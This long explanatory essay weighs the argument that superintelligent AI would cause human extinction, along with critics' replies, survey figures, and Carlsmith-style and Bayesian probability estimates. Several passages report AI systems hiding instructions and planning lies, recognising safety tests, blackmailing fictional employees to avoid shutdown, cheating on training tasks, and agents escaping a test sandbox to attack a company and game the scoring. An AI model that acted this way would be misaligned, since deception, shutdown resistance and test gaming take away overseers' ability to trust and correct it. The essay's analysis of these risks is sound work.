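Evolution may be the wrong comparison, however. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding instead, because breeders watch their animals and choose which ones to breed from. People who wanted friendly dogs were able to breed them this way. A defender of the book can answer that breeders began with wolves, which were already social, while AI training begins with random numbers. But developers have far more control than breeders, since they can specify the response they want in billions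 of cases. The human example shows that training can produce the wrong goals, but a single case from a process that nobody was steering can't show that this nearly always happens.

### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

MIRI says a system has a "goal" if it keeps steering towards some outcome and finds ways round obstacles, whether or not it has feelings or conscious desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, makes a new plan if an opponent blocks its current one. MIRI argues that any system that can complete long, difficult projects in the real world must have this persistence, and AI companies want to build such systems.

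An off switch is an obstacle to a system that persistently pursues a goal, and so is a person who wants to change that goal. More energy, materials and computers help with nearly any goal. The system wouldn't need to hate people to kill them, and MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

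MIRI adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, so most of the "lottery tickets" lose. But training doesn't choose goals at random, just as car factories don't arrange steel and glass at random. Most possible arrangements aren't cars, yet the factories make cars every day. The danger depends on which goals training tends to produce, so the lottery argument is only as strong as the argument from evolution.

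A system might also end up caring about people a little, along with many other things. That might be enough for it to keep them alive, since doing so would use very little of a superintelligence's resources. In MIRI's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely", and that even the scenarios in which people survive aren't especially good. The page gives little argument for this conclusion.

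MIRI asks readers to imagine the superintelligence in this conflict as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, fitting nearly 200 years of thinking into a week. MIRI concedes that experiments wouldn't speed up by the same factor, but expects a superintelligence to plan carefully, rely on simulations and work with very small machines or microbes, which can run experiments quickly.

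The law of comparative advantage gives economists a reason to hope that people would still be useful to a superintelligence, because even a country that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger side gains more by taking over than by trading. Once people had cars, they turned many of their surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

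Amodei largely agrees about the conflict. He thinks millions of copies of a powerful AI system would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. He also doubts that good AI systems would reliably hold bad ones in check, as Yann LeCun hopes, because companies use similar training methods and their systems might fail in the same way. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how likely AI systems are to attempt a takeover.

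### Only one try

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. They also think tests beforehand wouldn't help much, because a system that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

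Amodei reports evidence for this worry. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it behaved as if nobody were evaluating it, it became more misaligned. A model may therefore do well in a safety test only because it recognises the test.

The premise depends heavily on how quickly AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If some systems misbehave badly while people can still shut them down, developers get several attempts. One commenter discussing *The Problem* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, guessed that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover about a third as likely. If MIRI's figure is 90%, that would lower it to 30%, which is still a terrible risk but not a near-certainty.

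MIRI doubts that people would learn enough from the extra attempts. It expects many of the important problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. This would be true of a system that waits for a real opportunity to take power, but less true of one that blunders into bad behaviour early.

### A prediction meant to prevent itself

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that it isn't meant to express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which would be an honest warning even though a doctor might save the friend.

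MIRI's research leaders also make their estimate conditional, putting the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond soon and aggressively. That is well above many of the odds that leading researchers discuss, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives as 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

MIRI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide until scientists agree that they can build it safely. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects quickly. Governments would have to find out who is building advanced AI, track the computer chips, move the work to a limited number of secure, monitored sites, and decide in advance who would order a shutdown. MIRI hopes the off switch will appeal to people who don't expect extinction, since officials could also use it in smaller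 emergencies, such as AI systems getting stuck in loops with one another and slowing down the internet. Its staff helped write a draft treaty for the book's online resources.

All this is the opposite of fatalism about action, but some of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about research comes close to fatalism. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), they spent decades on research, came to believe that research would be "too little, too late", and turned to persuading the public. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would succeed, because too few people can tell a good solution from a fatal one. For MIRI, P(C given a) is about the same whether governments spend a little or a great deal on alignment research, but much lower if they ban superintelligence. A fatalist has to believe that it is the same in all three cases.

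MIRI also thinks that alignment may take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. If this statement describes the world's current course, it is consistent with the call for a ban, though readers could easily take it as resignation, especially after Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity". In MIRI's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call their early conversations with officials in Washington "promising". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, went on Clearer Thinking to discuss chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. The programme's list of questions includes whether resignation is itself part of the danger.

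The book's claim sounds like a prophecy when it is quoted without its condition. The host of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) kept the condition when he introduced Soares, summarising the book as saying that humanity will almost certainly end if it keeps going "down the path we're on".

### Amodei's objection

Amodei first describes the usual argument that AI will seek power. A company trains a model on a wide variety of tasks, and because gaining power helps with many of them, the model learns to seek power and continues to do so in the real world. He objects that people have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, neat theories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and it's especially hard to predict what a model will learn from millions of different tasks.

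He thinks the theory also rests on a hidden assumption that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models are messier than that. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike characters, or "personas". Later training seems to select one or more of these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Developers can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

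An experiment with Claude shows how odd the results can be. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, but some of the tasks made cheating possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways. According to Amodei, this happened because it had decided it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could, and that this would help them understand the tasks better.

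Optimists can cite this result because Claude wasn't pursuing power and new instructions were enough to fix the fault. Pessimists can cite it too, because the tasks came from Anthropic's real training process and the researchers had to find the fault before they could fix it, which might happen too late with a superintelligence.

Amodei accepts a more moderate argument, that AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that this could threaten humanity once the systems are powerful enough. People can recognise this risk without knowing what form it will take. A model might conclude that people deserve to die because they eat animals, for example, or that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

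Yudkowsky thinks Amodei has misunderstood the theory. He says a superintelligence that wants paperclips is just the easiest example to explain, and that one that wants a hundred different things would be equally dangerous. This is right if all hundred require matter and energy and none involves people's welfare. But it answers only part of Amodei's objection, because a model with strong habits, such as asking permission before doing anything drastic, might not seize power even when power would help it.

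Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that such quirks will probably disappear as AI systems become more capable, because he sees them as ways of coping with limitations. He thinks that even a system guided by virtues or rules would usually conclude that it should gain more power. Anthropic's studies of present models can't refute a prediction about much stronger ones, but he has little direct evidence for it either. He gets slight support from Amodei's own observation that models are becoming more coherent over long tasks because finishing those tasks requires it.

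### What Amodei means by "doomerism"

Amodei warns against two kinds of "doomerism". One is the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The other is thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He believes this caused a backlash. In a footnote he applies the same standard to his own side, saying that prophecies of salvation through AI are just as unhelpful as prophecies of doom.

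Mowshowitz calls the word a slur, or at least an attack on people instead of their arguments. He says any accurate description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction, so the resemblance can't count against it. He mostly blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by people with political and economic power. He also finds it ironic that the complaint about religion comes from the head of a company called Anthropic, in an essay that opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. He concedes some mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, which he criticised at the time.

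Mowshowitz is right that tone isn't evidence about AI. But Amodei also complains about substance, saying that people demanded drastic action on weak evidence. That may be true of some proposals and false of others, and the label makes it harder to tell which. Amodei doesn't name the people he has in mind, so a reader can't check whether they believed doom was inevitable, argued badly or only used frightening words. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe doom is inevitable, since they think a ban would work.

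Amodei was closer to fatalism than Yudkowsky and Soares about whether AI could be stopped. In the same essay he wrote that stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, was "fundamentally untenable", and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He still thought catastrophe was avoidable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was nearly certain unless people chose not to build superintelligence, which they considered possible. Someone who believed both that AI's arrival was inevitable and that catastrophe would almost certainly follow would be close to a full fatalist. Eight months after the essay, Amodei was asking companies to slow down, so he no longer thinks slowing is so hopeless.

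Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Amodei reverses the burden of proof. Stewart thinks the builders of a dangerous technology should have to show that it won't destroy the world. This is a fair point about policy, since a regulator wouldn't license a reactor just because nobody had proved it would explode. But it doesn't make Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate correct, because a project with a 10% risk of extinction can be far too dangerous to allow even if a forecast of 95% is wrong.

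### What people had and hadn't observed

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years after I. J. Good speculated about self-improving machines, nobody had observed any of three things that forecasts of AI extinction require: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resists correction. Models improved smoothly as companies spent more on them, and people came up with every major design change.

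Some of this is good evidence, since progress would probably look different if AI systems could already redesign themselves without help. But for most of those sixty years computers were far too weak to test the idea, so the long wait is only weak evidence against it. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 although spending rose nearly fivefold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as the best models approach that limit, even if the models are improving as fast as ever.

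Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also doesn't depend on all three phenomena. MIRI gives self-improvement as one of several reasons to expect systems far beyond human ability, along with faster hardware and the ease of adding more of it. Without self-improvement, superintelligence might come more slowly and leave more time to learn from failures, but the argument about goals would be unchanged. Nobody could observe lethal misalignment in a superintelligence before someone had built one.

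El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025. In January 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI was writing much of the company's code and already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models. He thought it might be only a year or two before one generation could build the next by itself. People were still directing the work, so this isn't yet the process that Good described, but it does weaken El Louadi's claim that progress comes only from more money, chips and human ideas.

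Early forms of misalignment had appeared before El Louadi wrote, so the entry for misalignment in El Louadi's table of risks, "none observed", was too strong. MIRI cites a January 2024 study in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and tried, ineptly, to work out when to lie. Amodei describes another experiment in which Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major companies often did the same. Researchers had set up both situations to see whether the models would misbehave, so neither result shows how often this happens in ordinary use. The breach that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, however, didn't come from a staged scenario.

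The two sides interpret flattery by AI models in opposite ways. El Louadi takes it as a sign that models defer to people too much, which makes them unlike a ruthless superintelligence. MIRI takes it as a sign that training for approval produces something other than honesty. Both descriptions of present models are fair, but they lead to different predictions about a model that no longer needs anyone's approval, and nobody has tested such a model.

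Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in academic papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024, a year before the book came out, and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. Many of the papers assumed that AI would eventually become conscious or self-aware. Almost none discussed the chips, money, politics and institutions that AI depends on.

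The point about consciousness doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because Stockfish wins at chess without being conscious. But a superintelligence that wanted to replace humanity would need factories, electricity and raw materials, and at first it would depend on people for all of them, so the point about material conditions does affect their argument. The 10,000-fold advantage in thinking that MIRI describes is a poor guide to how fast a superintelligence could produce these things. The same dependence also supports MIRI's programme, though, since governments can only control AI by controlling chips if AI needs chips.

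### From "serious" to "almost certain"

According to a review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Someone unsure about all three can still consider the risk serious, because something could go badly wrong if companies don't understand their systems and power is useful for many goals. Being nearly certain that everyone would die also requires believing that training will almost always produce goals that leave no room for people, and that developers won't find and fix this in time.

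Someone who gave each of the five premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together only about a 59% chance. To reach 90% overall, they would need about 98% for each. That may be reasonable for the premise that a system vastly more capable than people would win the conflict. Such confidence is much harder to justify for the premises about training and the second attempt, which rest mainly on analogies and on predictions about systems that don't yet exist.

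| Premise | What would weaken it | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't understand the systems they grow | Researchers inspect a model's workings and correctly predict what it will do in new situations | New models keep surprising their developers |
| Training doesn't settle a system's goals | Models keep the intended character in unfamiliar situations, without signs that they recognise a test | Fixes work in tests but fail in real use |
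| Most goals make power useful | More capable models still accept shutdown when it stops them finishing a task | More capable models resist shutdown more often, on ordinary tasks |
| A much more capable system would win | Slow experiments and building work keep limiting what AI can do | AI turns fast thinking into new weapons or materials within weeks |
| There is no second attempt | Serious failures come early, people contain them, and the fixes work in later models | Abilities jump suddenly, or models behave well until they have real power |

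Researchers can collect nearly all of this evidence before anyone builds a superintelligence, except for evidence of how a system behaves once it actually could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that nobody should build such a system. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might well agree, but would have more reason than Yudkowsky and Soares to weigh a ban against the cures it would delay.

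## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

Most estimates of the risk are well below the 90% or more that MIRI's research leaders defend. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so forecasters can't calculate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with fires. Instead, they divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask many people for an overall figure. They can then revise the result as researchers learn more about how AI systems behave.

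### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known breakdown comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He estimates how likely AI systems with three properties are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith's percentages are more than five years old, so they are useful mainly as an example of the method.

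| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | Collections of narrower systems may do the same work |
| Alignment: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and tests may reveal the rest |
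| Damage: some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures should have warned people |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| Catastrophe: the loss ruins humanity's future | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future anyway |

Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

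0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Changing one or two of the inputs moves the total a long way:

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| Alignment step at 80% | 10.3% |
| Alignment and disempowerment steps both at 80% | 20.6% |
| Alignment and disempowerment steps both at 20% | 1.3% |
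| Arrival and incentives certain, the rest unchanged | 9.9% |

Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for each step of his argument. He also says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He gives a number to state his view clearly enough for others to disagree with it, and he warns against giving it much weight.

The last row of the table is close to the situation in 2026. Companies have begun using AI agents for market research and for negotiating contracts with suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These agents may not fully meet Carlsmith's definition, but hardly anyone still doubts that companies want to build systems that would. Someone who accepted his other four figures in 2021 would therefore have nearly doubled their estimate without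 changing their mind about alignment.

### Too many steps, or too good a story

Yudkowsky calls the error he thinks calculations like this make the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a forecaster could make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each give a total probability of 35%, and twenty give 12%.

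It is also hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating the probability of a later one. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three failures has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Somebody who considers the failures separately will give each a 50% chance and multiply these to get a 12.5% chance that all three happen. The correct answer is 26%, because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other two more likely.

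Carlsmith discusses both problems and gives another reason why his total is too low. A catastrophe could skip a step, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he more or less concedes, because he had become used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his figures consistent. Giving the short version to people who had never seen the long one would be more informative.

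The opposite worry is that a vivid story makes a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a break in relations.

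Scenarios of AI catastrophe are often very detailed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two in which people gradually lose control of society to AI. He objects that in both, each problem makes the next one worse while nobody resists effectively. He expects people to notice, organise and fight over what is happening, which could slow the process, reverse it or send it in another direction. He is surely right that events could unfold in more ways than either scenario allows. But he also thinks the conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive, so adding it to a scenario doesn't always make the outcome better.

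Leaving gaps in a story has a similar effect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step in a scenario is not evidence for the whole scenario. A financial collapse or a regional war would leave people alive in many places and circumstances, and a forecaster who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive or recover. They decline to put a number on the risk. Carlsmith has some of the same doubt about his own argument, which he describes as "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong.

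Nobody knows which bias is larger, but breaking the estimate into steps at least helps people see where they disagree. If one person arrives at 1% and another at 20%, they may discover that they differ only about alignment and disempowerment, and can then look for evidence about those two steps.

### Experts against trained forecasters

A forecaster can also ask other people for their estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict things, held a tournament on the risks to humanity this century. About 170 people took part. Some were experts on AI or another danger, such as nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months and revised them.

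The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding a few people who said exactly zero.

Part of the gap probably comes from who becomes an expert. People who think AI may be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it, just as believers are more likely to study theology. The groups also tend to reason differently. Superforecasters usually begin with base rates and expect the world to change slowly, which works well for questions about next year's elections. AI experts are more likely to begin with a mechanism, such as the argument that most goals make power useful. Neither approach has a track record on human extinction. Both groups later underestimated how fast AI would improve on several tests, the superforecasters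 by more, but being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't make a forecaster wrong about extinction.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The institute then tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptical group at about 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. Koçak and colleagues note that this effort also brought the groups little closer together.

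Their own study of podcast guests traced most disagreements to forecasts and beliefs about causes, which may help explain why the two groups still disagree. Two people can settle a dispute about a present fact by looking it up, but they can't check a forecast about 2070 for decades, and by 2022 most of the participants had probably heard the main arguments. Answers to the questions that the 22 participants found for 2030 would have closed only a small part of the gap between them, so even good evidence in the next few years may change neither group's views much.

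### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four of them since 2016. It collected answers to the latest one in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

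In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

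With a response rate of 10%, the result depends on who answered. In a discussion of the previous round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to reply, the 40% who gave at least a 10% chance of permanent disaster would shrink to about 20% of the whole field. The factor of three is only a guess. The same correction would reduce the new figure of 51% but still leave it at about 26%.

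People who work on AI safety have given higher estimates in surveys and interviews. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told it that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it recruited interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented.

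| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None given | 10% |
| Leading figures in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 2100 | 25% |

These figures are hard to compare because the outcomes and dates differ. A permanent takeover that left everyone alive would count in the lower two rows but not in the upper two. Even within the 2023 survey round, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% varied between 38% and 51%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to that round's framing and to its connections with effective altruism. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader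 blames much of the criticism on misunderstandings, which she thinks her brief write-up of the 2022 round may have encouraged.

Statements by individuals are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) notes that Irving's coin-toss estimate has no date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams and Irving may therefore disagree more or less than the difference between their numbers.

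The word "catastrophic" can also cover much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, since it cost about $160 billion according to Carlsmith. When the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safety measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, whereas a fatalist would expect such measures to make no difference.

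The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This outcome is clear enough to check, but it excludes a takeover in which no one dies. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article calls the panel the best effort of its kind. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are still disturbingly high.

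An organisation can misreport the answers to a carefully worded question. The panel asked experts what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different claim. It corrected the report after critics complained, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

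A forecast also depends on what the forecaster expects people to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low estimates would then be no argument against regulation, because they depend on it. A high estimate doesn't settle what to do either. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers wanted AI to progress faster than it was and 34% wanted slower progress, though 72% wanted more safety research.

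Agreement between many sources can also be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and they typically answered about 10%. Kauk warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts, so 241 answers provide little more evidence than one. Some researchers who answer "10%" may also be repeating a number they have seen in the polls.

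There is no way to test the answers to any of these surveys. When a weather forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of such days, but no such check exists for extinction. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. The two statements are compatible if the 10% means only that he finds the danger serious and can't rule it out, but not if he claims to know that 10% is a better estimate than 3% or 30%.

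### How evidence moves an estimate

Breaking the estimate into steps shows which step each piece of evidence from AI systems bears on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reworked Carlsmith's premises in this way, adding narrower claims that researchers could investigate. One was that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests has since supported part of that claim, but it provides little evidence about whether such a system would seek power.

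The most discussed evidence of 2026 came from an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. OpenAI later invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat it.

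This affects several of Carlsmith's steps in different directions. It makes the alignment step more likely, because the agents pursued a high score in a way that no developer wanted. It is weaker evidence for the damage step, since the harm was far below $1 trillion and the agents were pursuing a test result, not lasting power. It may even make disempowerment less likely, because OpenAI contained the agents and paused some training, and the leaders of several companies called for a slower pace. Carlsmith had thought it plausible that failures would grow more severe while people still managed to contain them, and that bad ones would lead to new laws and safety standards. He also warned that a system with long-term goals might behave well until people could no longer stop it, leaving no early failure to learn from.

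The year's events alarmed some researchers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who once worked out how much a survey might exaggerate such fears, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Other evidence is more encouraging. Developers have found ways to correct some misbehaviour during training, as Anthropic did when Claude began to see itself as bad after cheating. In a system card of September 2026 (the safety report that a company publishes with a model), Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low. But Anthropic was assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her, and the same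 caution applies to a system card. The rating also covers only the model Anthropic tested, and doesn't show that the risk from a much more capable successor would be low.

### One update, worked through

Bayes' rule applies to this evidence as it does to prophecies. We can use it to test the alignment step in Carlsmith's argument, which says that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Suppose a person starts with his 40% probability for this step. All the other numbers here are invented to illustrate the method.

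She then learns that AI agents have broken out of a test and attacked a company. She thinks there was a 60% chance of hearing about such an incident by now if alignment is hard, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The second figure is well above zero because companies run enormous numbers of tests and only the failures make the news, so some agents might escape from a badly built environment even if alignment is fairly easy.

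In 100 imaginary worlds, alignment is hard in 40, and 24 of those have an incident. It is easier in the other 60, and 18 of those have one. Of the 42 worlds with an incident, alignment is hard in 24, so her estimate rises to

24 / 42 ≈ 57%

Next, a company reports that its newest model has a low risk of misalignment. She thinks such a report had a 50% chance of appearing if alignment is hard and an 80% chance if it isn't. Of the 24 remaining hard worlds, 12 have the report, and so do 14.4 of the 18 easier ones:

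12 / (12 + 14.4) ≈ 45%

If she treats the arrival of advanced AI and the incentives to build it as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the later steps, her estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe rises from 9.9% to 14.1% after the incident, then falls to 11.2% after the report.

Someone else might think the incident shows only that OpenAI built a poor test environment. They would consider it equally likely whether or not alignment is hard, and would stay at 40%. A pessimist might say it was 90% likely if alignment is hard and only 10% likely if it isn't, and so move from 40% to 86%. Experts and forecasters can agree about what happened and still disagree about how likely it was in each case, which is another reason why discussion closes so little of the gap between them.

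The report should also count for less if the company wrote it without outside checks. A model that can detect tests can behave well in them, so a reassuring report may be nearly as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy. If she puts the chance of a reassuring report when alignment is hard at 70% instead of 50%, the report lowers her estimate only from 57% to 54%. Outside evaluators would make the evidence stronger, though they too would have to deal with models that can detect tests.

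She shouldn't repeat the first calculation for every new incident, because the incidents aren't independent. Other developers disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did, but companies use similar training methods and tests, and they look harder for their own failures once another company has admitted one. People who count each incident as separate evidence make the same mistake as an interpreter of prophecy who counts three products of computing as three signs.

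### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

Some critics think the argument relies too heavily on the size of the possible harm. By that reasoning, they say, even a minute chance of extinction can justify any sacrifice if extinction is bad enough. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a term Yudkowsky coined. It refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God even if he is unlikely to exist.

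Suppose that a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill 100 billion billion people in another universe if he doesn't get it. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Multiplying the two gives

10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁸

or 100 million expected deaths, which seems to make paying the only decent choice. If the passer-by still refuses, the stranger can simply threaten more people. Almost everyone agrees that handing over the money would be absurd, but philosophers disagree about which part of the reasoning to reject.

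The usual reply is that the stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are not tiny. People insure their houses against risks much smaller than 10%, and no government would license an airliner with even a 0.38% chance of crashing. The argument also works without counting vast numbers of future people. A 0.38% chance of extinction comes to about 30 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today. One commenter on Hanania's article thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since people should try to make either risk many times smaller.

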